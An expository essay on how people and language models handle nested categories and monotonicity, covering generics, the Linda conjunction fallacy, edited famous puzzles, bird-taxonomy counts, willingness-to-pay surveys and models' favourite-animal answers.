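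### "Bears", "all bears" and "some bears"

A model cannot fairly be said to break the rules of inclusion unless it distinguishes generics, such as "birds can fly", from claims about all birds. In a 2002 experiment by Susan Gelman and colleagues, both adults and four-year-olds made this distinction. They were most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear after hearing that all bears have it, less willing after hearing the generic claim that bears have it, and least willing after hearing that some bears do.

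Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated this with models that accept both images and text. They first tested whether ten models could recognise objects and understand "all" and "some". Only Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B did well enough to continue. These two then judged whether a property applied to a member of each of 100 categories, with 40 variations in wording, and their answers followed the same order as people's.

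The difference was not just a reaction to the word "all". In the middle layers of the 8B model, internal activity for "every bear" was close to that for "all bears", and activity for "a bear" was close to that for "bears". The researchers did not test whether this arrangement causes the answers.

Other experiments suggest that many models treat generics too much like universal statements. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for about 17,000 generics, such as sparrows (an example) and penguins (an exception) for "birds can fly". They found that models overgeneralise, as people do, and sometimes struggle to reason about exceptions.

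Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics, such as "birds fly". One pattern, the Penguin Principle, is that information about a narrower category overrides information about a wider one. If birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is a penguin, a reasoner should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Several of the strongest models did well on many patterns, but most models either failed to distinguish a reasonable default conclusion from a certain one or treated generics as universal statements.

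Reasoning step by step often lowered accuracy here. Among models that scored above 75 per cent without it, accuracy fell by 11 per cent on average, though the size of the drop varied widely. The same technique had reduced errors in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment. The difference may arise because writing out the steps encourages models to apply a strict standard of proof, which helps them judge validity but not conclusions that are only meant to be reasonable.

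Researchers can also easily mistake a model's general instability for sensitivity to exceptions. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) describes a control for this. After a model accepts that birds fly, the experimenters tell it that penguins don't and ask again. In other runs, they tell it that owls fly, or that hoes can be used to cut grass. If the model also changes its answer after hearing about hoes, the exception probably wasn't why it changed its answer in the penguin runs.

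How well a model understands "all" also affects whether it appears to commit the inclusion fallacy. In Padmanabhan, Song and Misra's preliminary tests, many of the models did no better than chance when every object in a group had a property and they were asked whether all of them had it. They tended to answer "no", even after reading that 20 of the 20 blocks on a table were red. A model with this tendency would rate a claim about all birds below the same claim about ostriches, and so appear to avoid the fallacy.

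## Probabilities and sizes of nested sets

Questions about how probable or numerous something is don't need the word "all", so a model can't do well on them just by rejecting sweeping claims. The best-known human violation of monotonicity is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more likely to be true than "A".

### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people to rank eight statements about Linda, the philosophy graduate whom Shafir and colleagues later borrowed for their own experiment. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so these categories are nested in the same way as robins and birds. The rule also follows from multiplication:

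P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller),

because P(feminist | teller) can't be more than 1. If Linda has a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller, and 90 per cent of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4.5 per cent.

Between 85 and 90 per cent of people in each of three groups ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. Training made little difference. The error was made by 85 per cent of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and statistics, and by 89 per cent of undergraduates with no such background.

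Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by representativeness, which is how well an instance matches a category or, more broadly, how well an outcome matches its possible source. Typicality is one form of this, as a robin is more representative of birds than a penguin is. Linda sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller, so she matches "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller". When 88 other students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group, their average ranks correlated .98 with the average ranks for probability.

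Representativeness does not have to follow category inclusion. Tversky and Kahneman note that a chicken is a worse example of a bird than of an animal, and that rice is a poor example of a vegetable but a good example of a food. Representativeness does not have to follow frequency either. In one group of Stanford students, 68 per cent said it was more representative of a female student there to weigh 124 to 125 pounds than to weigh over 135, but 78 per cent of another group said that more of the women weighed over 135 pounds than 124 to 125. People can evidently distinguish representativeness from frequency when a question makes the difference obvious.

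People who see both statements may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer isn't an error. This reading may explain some of the original errors, but clearly not all of them. To discourage it, the researchers asked 119 students to rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9, which makes sense even if one statement includes the other. The feminist bank teller averaged 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5, and 82 per cent of the students rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the researchers reworded the broader statement to make clear that it included both feminists and non-feminists, the error rate fell to 57 per cent. When students chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56 per cent picked the feminist bank teller, which could never be the better bet. The lowest error rate was 36 per cent, among graduate students who had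 taken several statistics courses and rated the statements.

People make the same mistake with counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" there would be in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Here the explanation is availability, or how easily examples come to mind. In a minute, students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" but only 2.9 with "n" in sixth place.

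### Tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Zhu and Griffiths ran an early test of whether a language model's probabilities fit together in 2024. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe it, they asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events and combined the answers in ways that should give zero, such as

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*).

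GPT-4's totals differed systematically from zero, in a pattern similar to that in people's answers. The totals don't directly test inclusion, since a model's answers can total zero and still commit the conjunction fallacy. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for *A*, 0.3 for *B*, 0.4 for both and 0.2 for either give a total of zero, but "both" can't be more probable than *A*.

When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 the same question repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability. Random variation is therefore most likely to make it rate a narrower event as more probable than the broader event containing it when both are near the middle of the scale.

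Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested monotonicity. They used GPT-4o to write claims of uncertain truth, kept 517, and gave each a more specific and a more general version. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. A more general version would also allow equal averages. They checked the versions by hand and avoided absurd additions, such as left-handed people also being twice as tall, because these so obviously make a claim less likely that any model could judge them correctly.

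Seven models then gave a probability for each statement. On average, they rated the original claim as more probable than its more specific version in 58 per cent of pairs, and as less probable than its more general version in 72 per cent. GPT-4o scored 66 and 74 per cent, though on a smaller sample of 100 pairs for each test.

These figures overstate how often the models broke monotonicity, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They argue that the broader claim in each pair is always at least slightly more probable. That may be true, but a model that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent could easily give both claims the same number. Freedman and Toni also invited the models, in the prompt, to give moderate probabilities when unsure, which would push answers closer together.

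A different way of reading the answers supports this concern. The researchers averaged the five numbers a model was most likely to print, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one it printed. This gives finer values, so ties should be rarer. The scores of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, rose by between 5 and 10 points. But GPT-4o still failed on 24 per cent of the specific claims and 17 per cent of the general ones, which seems too many for rounding to explain.

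It is less clear why the specific claims caused more trouble, since both tests compare a broader claim with a narrower one. The specific versions may have added plausible details, as the Linda problem does. They may also just have been closer in probability to the originals.

### Conjunctions and growing evidence

Newer models seem to do much better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) mainly studies whether models overestimate the chance of good outcomes, but also reports two other tests on five models.

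| Model | Conjunction violations | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The model received each question in a separate message, so it could not compare the conjunction with the broader event. Tversky and Kahneman similarly gave the two statements to different people, who did just as badly as people who saw both. This makes the low rates in models more impressive. The low rates also can't come from a model reading "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist", because nothing in the message would suggest the contrast.

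The test was small, however. It had 50 questions in 10 sets, and the rates move in steps of 5 points, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model. If so, Haiku's 5 per cent is a single violation, and a model that made the error 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. Results from translated versions provide some evidence that the low rates were not due to chance. Sonnet's rate was zero in nine of ten languages and 5 per cent in Japanese, while Haiku's ranged from 5 to 15 per cent.

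The dose-response test checks whether a probability moves steadily in one direction as evidence accumulates. For example, a student's chance of passing an exam should rise as the description changes from no practice papers to two, then five, then ten. The test has 96 questions in 24 ladders of four steps, which gives 72 pairs of neighbouring steps. A reversal is a move in the wrong direction between two neighbouring steps. Opus had reversals in 21 of the 72 pairs.

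This requirement differs from inclusion because students who did exactly five practice papers are not a subset of those who did exactly two. A reversal here conflicts only with the reasonable assumption that more practice helps, not with the laws of probability.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects one-step rules, such as the one for conjunctions, more readily than it teaches a model to update consistently over several steps. They compared models before and after post-training only for optimism, so this explanation is untested. Random variation could also explain many of the reversals, since neighbouring steps may differ by only a few points, whereas adding a second event can lower the probability by much more.

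A model can obey the conjunction rule and still give incoherent probabilities. In the main part of *OptimismBench*, models gave the probability that something would succeed and, in a separate message, the probability that it would fail. These should add up to 100 per cent. Sonnet's answers added up to about 92 per cent on average and Gemini Flash 3's to about 105, although neither model had broken the conjunction rule in English.

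Asking a model to imitate people can also bring the fallacy back. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's ratings in the Linda problem with those of six models acting as "digital twins", or stand-ins for human participants. All six rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. People's average ratings were 3.38 for the feminist bank teller and 2.43 for the bank teller, a gap of 0.95. Four of the models had a larger gap, up to 2.70 for Qwen 2.5 Max. A model that is meant to imitate people should make their mistakes, so these ratings aren't good evidence of how the same models would reason as assistants. A tester who asks a model to play a typical person may therefore be measuring how the model represents people.

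### Edited versions of famous problems

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with the answer. A model could therefore get it right by repeating the published answer, without using the fact that one category contains the other. One way to check is to test the model on problems with the same logic but different details.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes fast decisions for other software and returns a choice with probabilities instead of written text. They asked it whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. They used the original problem and an edited one, and asked each 500 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs.

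Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. On the edited version, it gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3 per cent.

The 500 repetitions show that Jev's answer to each problem is stable, but they cover only two problems. To find out whether the failure was a fluke, the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of the 15,000 answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. It was right 52 per cent of the time when the conjunction came second and 40 per cent when it came first. In two scenarios, reversing the options changed its accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent.

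Imperatrice and colleagues say that their results don't establish memorisation as the cause of the perfect score on the original, though it is a natural explanation. The 30 scenarios differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and how plausible the added detail was, and any of these could affect the answer. Jev also answered three edited brainteasers correctly every time, so editing a famous problem doesn't always make it fail. Since Jev is built for quick decisions, its results are weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

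If a model answers by recognising a problem, it should also make the opposite mistake and give the famous answer when it no longer applies. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* using 97 "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles with small edits that make the answers obvious. Their version of the Linda problem adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The description now states the answer, and neither option contains the other.

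OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, chose the bank teller. In its explanation, it named the Linda problem, listed the usual options and correctly explained why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, but this answered a different question from the one it had been asked.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 79 to 18 per cent, o1's from 87 to 60, and the newer o3's from 88 to 74. These drops exaggerate how often models would fail on a random edit, because the unpuzzle writers were told to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer, and to try again if they didn't.

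Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, which suggests that the familiar wording had misled them. For example, o1's score rose from 50 to 59 per cent and o3's from 75 to 80. But models wrote the new versions, and the researchers kept a version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which would raise the scores even if familiarity had no effect. The written solutions are better evidence that familiarity misled the models, because in 22 of the 97 unpuzzles o1 gave a wrong answer with almost the same solution as the original puzzle's.

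More recent models still show some of this weakness. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 0.96 on standard exercises but 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by over 20 per cent when the researchers disguised well-known problems, and by up to 34 per cent when they added a misleading suggestion to the prompt.

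A model's answer to the Linda problem is poor evidence of whether it uses category inclusion. New problems with nested categories are better evidence, especially alongside similar problems in which the categories aren't nested. A model that always picks the shorter description would pass the nested problems but fail the others.

### Counting species of birds

Biological classification provides many nested sets that aren't used in textbook puzzles. Biologists place each species in a genus, each genus in a family and each family in an order, so a genus can't have more species than its family, or a family more than its order. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a forum post from July 2026 by an independent data scientist, uses this constraint to test six models on birds.

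The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The author asked about each genus, family and order in a separate session, so a model could not look back at earlier answers to make a new one agree. Some groups were stable, while others, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*, were under revision. The author compared the estimates with a standard list of the world's birds, but the list is not needed to check whether they respect inclusion.

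Each model gave three numbers for the size of a group. The middle one, p50, is a value that the true size is equally likely to be above or below. The model should think there is a 10 per cent chance that the true size is below p10, and a 90 per cent chance that it is below p90. Inclusion constrains all three. If a family is at least as large as its genus in every possible case, then for any number *x*,

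P(family size ≤ *x*) ≤ P(genus size ≤ *x*),

so p10, p50 and p90 for the family must each be at least as high as the same figure for the genus. A family's p10 can still be lower than the genus's p50, because a cautious low estimate for one group doesn't have to exceed a middling estimate for another.

There were only two strict violations, both by Haiku. A more common error was to give a genus and its family the same size. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this, and their written reasoning showed that they had confused the two levels. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus did not make this error.

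A model can give a genus and its family the same number of species without violating monotonicity, and sometimes this is correct. The osprey family, for example, has only one genus, so both contain the same species. When a family has several genera, equal sizes are wrong, but a test that only checks whether the genus is larger than the family will miss the mistake. Asking how many species belong to the family but not to the genus would reveal it, because a model that had confused the two levels should answer zero.

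The author says that the sample of 54 for each model is too small to separate the best models from one another, and roughly estimates that telling Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000. The contrast between weaker and stronger models is more believable because the author also found it in the written reasoning, but it comes from one person's informal study.

The sizes of these groups also make strict violations unlikely. If a genus has 10 species and its family has 100, a model could overestimate the genus and underestimate the family by a factor of three each, and its answers of 30 and 33 would still be in the right order. A low rate of violations may therefore reflect rough knowledge of how big families and genera usually are, rather than reasoning from the fact that a family contains its genera.

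The weaker models tended to underestimate the size of groups that include recognised extinct species. If a model counted extinct species in one session and left them out in another, it could make a genus look larger than its family only because it had interpreted the question differently. Specifying whether to include extinct species would remove the ambiguity.

The benchmark wasn't designed to test typicality, and it has no close equivalent of the question about words ending in "-ing", where the smaller set comes to mind more easily than the larger one. A similar question could compare parrots with Psittacopasseres, a little-known clade that consists of parrots and perching birds such as robins and crows. A model that judged size by how easily it could recall examples might give parrots the higher number, although the clade has thousands more species.

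## How people value a category through its typical members

People often judge how probable or numerous something is by the examples that come to mind, and they seem to value categories in a similar way. Daniel Kahneman, who devised the Linda problem with Amos Tversky, argued in his Nobel lecture of December 2002 that the same mental shortcut leads people to misjudge probabilities and to put inconsistent prices on sets of things.

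### Judgment by prototype

Suppose someone values each crow at 8 and each robin at 5, and wants to save ten crows from an oil spill. If each bird adds its full value, saving the crows is worth 80. Saving ten robins as well raises the total to 130 but lowers the average per bird from 8 to 6.5.

According to Kahneman, averages come to mind more easily than totals. When people think about a set of fairly similar things, they form an impression of a typical member, or prototype. If a question calls for a total, they often answer with the prototype's value instead, without noticing. Representativeness, which explains the answers about Linda, was the original example of this shortcut.

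If people value a category by its typical member, they should make two errors. They should neglect size, because twenty crows have the same average value as ten. They should also violate monotonicity, because adding less valued robins to the crows lowers the average value while raising the total. Kahneman considers violations of monotonicity the stronger evidence. Almost everyone knows that saving more birds is better, and a few people acting on that knowledge are enough to contradict a prediction of complete size neglect.

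The average is the right answer if someone will get one bird drawn at random, which is the case betweenness covers. It is wrong only when the question is about the whole set.

### Paying to save 2,000 birds or 200,000

The survival of wild birds has no market price, so economists often estimate its value with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for it. Exxon hired a team to test this method after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. The company had an interest in the method failing, but the researchers say it did not influence how they ran the studies.

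Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, recruited shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. They told the shoppers that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would save the birds but raise prices. Each shopper stated the most their household would agree to pay per year. Shoppers received one of three versions of the survey, each with a different number of birds. The last column divides the average payment by the number of birds.

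| Birds saved per year | Valid answers | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Some people may have taken the number of birds into account. Individual answers ranged from nothing to over $1,000, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed at least twice as many people to detect differences of the size they found. But even if the $8 difference is real, it is tiny for a hundredfold increase in birds.

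One possible reply from economists is that each extra bird may be worth less than the one before, so saving a hundred times as many need not be worth a hundred times as much. Kahneman's account also allows for this. But diminishing value would explain these averages only if the first 2,000 birds were worth $80 to a household and the next 198,000 only $8.

The survey's design offers more plausible explanations. It described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route. Someone who cared about the population's survival rather than individual birds could reasonably see little difference between these. Desvousges and colleagues had also found in early discussions that many people estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. They reworded the question to discourage this, but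 anyone who still thought about costs had little reason to pay more for more birds, because the proposal was always to put nets over the ponds.

Each shopper also saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, notes in his foreword to the 2010 edition that people in a shop can compare the alternatives. He cites a later study in which people who chose between several levels of protection were more sensitive to size, but he says this sensitivity is still hard to detect.

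Showing people several sizes only partly corrects their neglect of size. Kahneman describes an experiment in which people said how much they would contribute to help species that differed in popularity and in how far their populations had fallen. Contributions rose slightly with the size of the fall, by about the same number of dollars for popular and unpopular species. If people value each animal of a popular species more, a larger fall should add more dollars for that species. Kahneman attributes the result to people starting from their feeling about the species and then making a small adjustment for size.

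### When a part is worth as much as the whole

The groups of birds in the Atlanta survey differed only in size. Other surveys have compared a good with one of its parts, which is closer to comparing birds with robins. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for better rescue equipment and personnel, which are only part of it. The answers were about the same, which economists call an embedding effect. In an earlier survey that Kahneman mentions, Toronto residents offered nearly as much to clean up the lakes in one small region of Ontario as to clean up every lake in the province.

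Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, points out that Kahneman and Knetsch's data contain two different embedding effects. In one, people offer less for a good if they have just priced a larger one that includes it. This is easy to justify, since someone who has already agreed to pay for disaster preparedness has less money left and less need for extra equipment. That reasoning can't explain the other effect, in which two groups of people, each pricing one good, give the same answer for the part and the whole. People might have thought that equipment and personnel were the only part of disaster preparedness worth paying for, but it is hard to believe they thought only one region's lakes were worth paying for.

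Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people are buying moral satisfaction, which a small good cause can provide as well as a large one. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reported eleven experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with this idea and also counted against the suggestion that people set aside a limited budget for each kind of cause.

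In an embedding test, Desvousges and colleagues asked some shoppers how much they would pay for local response centres that would prevent 90 per cent of the environmental damage from oil spills of under 50,000 gallons. They asked other shoppers about the same centres plus regional ones, which would prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. Shoppers offered an average of $144 for the local centres alone and $95 for both kinds together.

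Diminishing value can't explain a lower price for the larger programme, because an addition that is worth less than the previous one still never lowers the total. Averaging could explain it, because the regional centres were less effective and lowered the programme's average effectiveness. But the median was $50 in both groups, which suggests that a few very high answers produced much of the gap. When the researchers asked other shoppers to accept or reject a fixed price, they found no significant difference. The evidence that people didn't value the larger programme more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they valued it less.

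### When adding something lowers the price

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found a clearer case of a larger set being valued less. He asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale with two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces.

| How students saw the sets | 24-piece set | 40-piece set |
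|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets together | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only the larger set would have offered about $42 if they had paid the same amount per intact piece as those who saw only the smaller one. Their actual offers were close to $25, which is roughly what they would have offered if the price depended on the share of pieces that were intact. The economist John List found a similar effect with sets of baseball cards in a real market, so it isn't limited to imaginary purchases.

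Hsee's own explanation, which doesn't involve averaging over pieces, is that people who see only one option rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken pieces are bad. He found the same reversal with ice cream, which has no separate pieces to average. Students who saw only one serving offered $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup and $1.66 for 8 ounces in a cup too large for it. Students who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

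Hsee also cautions that students who saw only one set did not knowingly prefer the worse one. They never compared the sets, so the inconsistency was between groups of students, not within any one student's judgments. The same applies to the shoppers who priced birds.

Another of his experiments suggests a problem with using ratings to compare a category with its members. Students rated the giver of a $45 scarf as more generous than the giver of a $55 coat (5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6). He had told them that the shop's scarves cost $5 to $50 and its coats $50 to $500, so they seem to have judged each gift against others of its kind. Someone rating robins might similarly compare them with other birds, but compare birds with other animals when rating birds. The two ratings would then be on different scales, so rating birds above every kind of bird would not necessarily violate betweenness.

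Seeing both options together corrects the error only if people notice that one includes the other. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more. They had experienced both trials without realising that one contained the other, much as people can know that ostriches are birds without using that fact. According to Kahneman, most would have chosen differently if they had understood that the longer trial contained the shorter one.

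### Feelings about a name

People can also say how much they would pay for a cause without much information about what it includes. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) described each public problem in a brief "headline" and gave one sentence on how to deal with it. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others gave ratings. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), a related study of threats to health and the environment, reports that average payments for 16 issues correlated highly with simple ratings of each threat's importance.

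Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, conclude that such dollar amounts are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. Someone who offers $50 to save birds may just be expressing how strongly they feel about birds. That would explain why the number of birds hardly matters, and it wouldn't require the person to think of any particular bird.

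A category's name may still affect how people value it by bringing a typical member to mind. Kahneman notes that hearing the name of a familiar social group evokes its stereotype. Someone who reacts positively to "birds" could be reacting to the word itself or to the robin it brings to mind, and a single price can't show which.

### Attitudes towards groups and their members

If people value a group through its typical members, their attitude to the group should better predict how they treat typical members than how they treat unusual ones. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Diane Mackie found that people's attitudes to a social group predicted their behaviour towards a member better when that member matched their idea of a typical one.

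This finding links a group's value to typicality, but it doesn't show that people derive that value from a typical member. Someone's attitude to a group could be a fair average of how they feel about all its members. It would still predict their behaviour towards typical members better than towards unusual ones if the typical members are close to that average. The attitude could also come from the group's name, and people may not think of the name when they meet someone who doesn't fit it. The finding does suggest that a person's attitude to birds could be a poor guide to how they feel about penguins, even if they know that penguins are birds.

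Liking can also be connected to typicality through ideals, the qualities that best serve a purpose people have for a category. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by shared attributes. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, tested whether it also depends on ideals. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is to have no calories. Few foods have none, but the fewer calories a food has, the better an example it is.

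Barsalou studied ordinary categories and categories that people form to serve a goal, such as diet foods. Closeness to the ideal predicted typicality in both kinds, but similarity to the average member predicted it only in ordinary categories. People's estimates of how often they encountered something as a member of the category also predicted typicality in both kinds, but general familiarity did not. In a second experiment, he found that both ideals and similarity to the average can cause differences in typicality, and that their influence can change with context.

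A correlation between liking a member and judging it typical is therefore hard to interpret. People might like robins because they are typical birds, or consider them typical partly because they sing well and people want birds to sing. Rosch told her students not to rate members by how much they liked them, but this wouldn't remove the influence of an ideal that helps make a member a good example. People don't always like a category's ideals, though. A weapon can be ideal because it is deadly, and someone who considers it an excellent example may still hate it. Weapons could therefore help separate liking from typicality.

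### Three accounts and how to test them

A person, or any other chooser, could value a category in at least three ways. They could average over its members, value a typical member, or react to the category's name. Kahneman's account combines the first two, because he describes the prototype in terms of averages. But the two can differ. In the earlier example, the average bird was worth 5.6 and the typical bird, a robin, was worth 5.

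The Atlanta survey can't distinguish between these accounts, because the average bird, the typical bird and the word "waterfowl" were the same in every version. The dinnerware study is more informative. A typical piece was intact in both sets, so someone who judged each set by a typical piece would have offered about the same for both. The lower price for the larger set fits averaging better, although it also fits Hsee's explanation.

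If a category's value is the average of its members' values, it should depend on the proportions of different members. Suppose a tester offers one bird drawn at random from an aviary with 60 per cent robins, 30 per cent crows and 10 per cent ostriches, then swaps the proportions of crows and ostriches. The average value falls from 5.6 to 4.4, but robins are still the typical birds and the category is still called "birds".

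A test of whether a chooser values an aviary by its typical bird should use equal numbers of robins and ostriches. The tester tells some choosers that the robins are noisy at night and others that the ostriches are. Suppose the news lowers the value of either kind by 2 points. A chooser who averages over the birds should then value the aviary 1 point less in both cases, while one who values it by its typical bird should value it less only after the news about robins. Noise is a suitable fault because it should make a robin less appealing without making it a worse example of a bird.

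If people are reacting to a category's name, their reaction should change when the name changes, even if the members stay the same. For example, "the pigeon family" and "the dove family" name the same biological group, but many people probably prefer the second. The two names might bring different birds to mind, so the tester should show the same list of species and the same photograph of a typical member with both.

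| Change | Averaging | Typical member | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostriches replace some crows | Value falls | No change | No change |
| Robins are noisy, or ostriches are | Equal fall in both cases | Value falls only for robins | No change |
| "Pigeon family" becomes "dove family" | No change | No change | Value changes |

Each chooser should see only one version. Kahneman recommends this for studying intuitive preferences, because people who see several versions can tell what the experimenter changed and may adjust their answers accordingly.

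## Favourites in wide and narrow categories

Language models most often name the octopus as their favourite animal, although it isn't a typical one. If a model gives this answer, for whatever reason, category inclusion requires it to give the same answer for any narrower category that contains octopuses.

### Octopuses, dolphins and dogs

In *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models from five developers for their favourite animal, 113 times each. Of the 2,486 answers, 37 per cent were the octopus, 24 per cent the dolphin and 12 per cent the dog. The tiger came next with 4.8 per cent, almost entirely because Grok 3 named it repeatedly. Only 0.3 per cent were lions, and no model named a horse, bear, rabbit or shark.

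The DeepSeek chat model in Harrington's survey almost always named the octopus, while DeepSeek V3-0324 named the lion in the one-word census. The two may be different versions, so the comparison is only approximate.

Harrington then replaced "favourite" with other words.

| Question | Answers collected | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal | 2,486 | Octopus 37%, dolphin 24%, dog 12% |
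| Most wonderful animal | 3,402 | Octopus, dolphin and dog in the top three |
| Best animal | 1,701 | Dog 78% |
| Most likeable animal | 1,323 | Dog 94% |
| Greatest animal | 1,008 | Whale or blue whale over 40%, human 16% |

The models seem to have treated "greatest" as a question about size or achievement. When Harrington asked "What animal do you think is the greatest?" instead, the models rarely named whales, and the share of answers naming humans fell to 6 per cent. Adding "do you think" raised the octopus's share by an average of 19 percentage points in three of the four new wordings, and lowered the dog's by an average of 14 points across all four.

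A model can call the dog the best animal and the octopus its favourite without contradicting itself, because "best" and "favourite" imply different standards. Contraction consistency applies only if the standard stays the same, so a tester should not ask for the "best" animal and then for a "favourite" mollusc.

### Second favourites

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked the same question of four leading models of the time: ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. He started ten new chats with each. The models chose the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats. Gemini chose the dolphin in the other three.

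This is a much higher share than Harrington found. Harrington suggests that the wider range of models in his survey explains part of the gap. He also sent his questions directly to the models, whereas chat services usually add hidden instructions from the developer.

Schwitzgebel then began 12 more chats, three per model, by asking for the model's *second* favourite animal. The models named the octopus in 11 of them. When he then asked for their favourite, they named crows, ravens or the crow family in eight chats, the octopus in two, and an owl and a humpback whale in one each. In one chat, Gemini named the octopus as both its second favourite and its favourite.

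No single ranking can put the octopus first and second. Random variation doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a model draws a new ranking of animals at the start of every chat. The octopus still can't hold both places in any one ranking, so

P(octopus is second) ≤ 1 − P(octopus is first).

The octopus came first in 37 of 40 chats, or 92.5 per cent, so it should come second in at most 7.5 per cent. It came second in 11 of 12 chats, or 92 per cent. Forty chats give only a rough estimate of how often it comes first, but even if the true share were 80 per cent, the chance of it coming second in 11 or more of 12 chats would be about one in five million.

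A likely explanation is that the models named a second favourite without first selecting a favourite. "Second favourite animal" may prompt the answer "octopus" just as "favourite animal" does, and a model that has already put the octopus second must then name a different animal as its first choice. Asking for both favourites in one reply, best first, would test this. If the explanation is right, the models should again name the octopus first.

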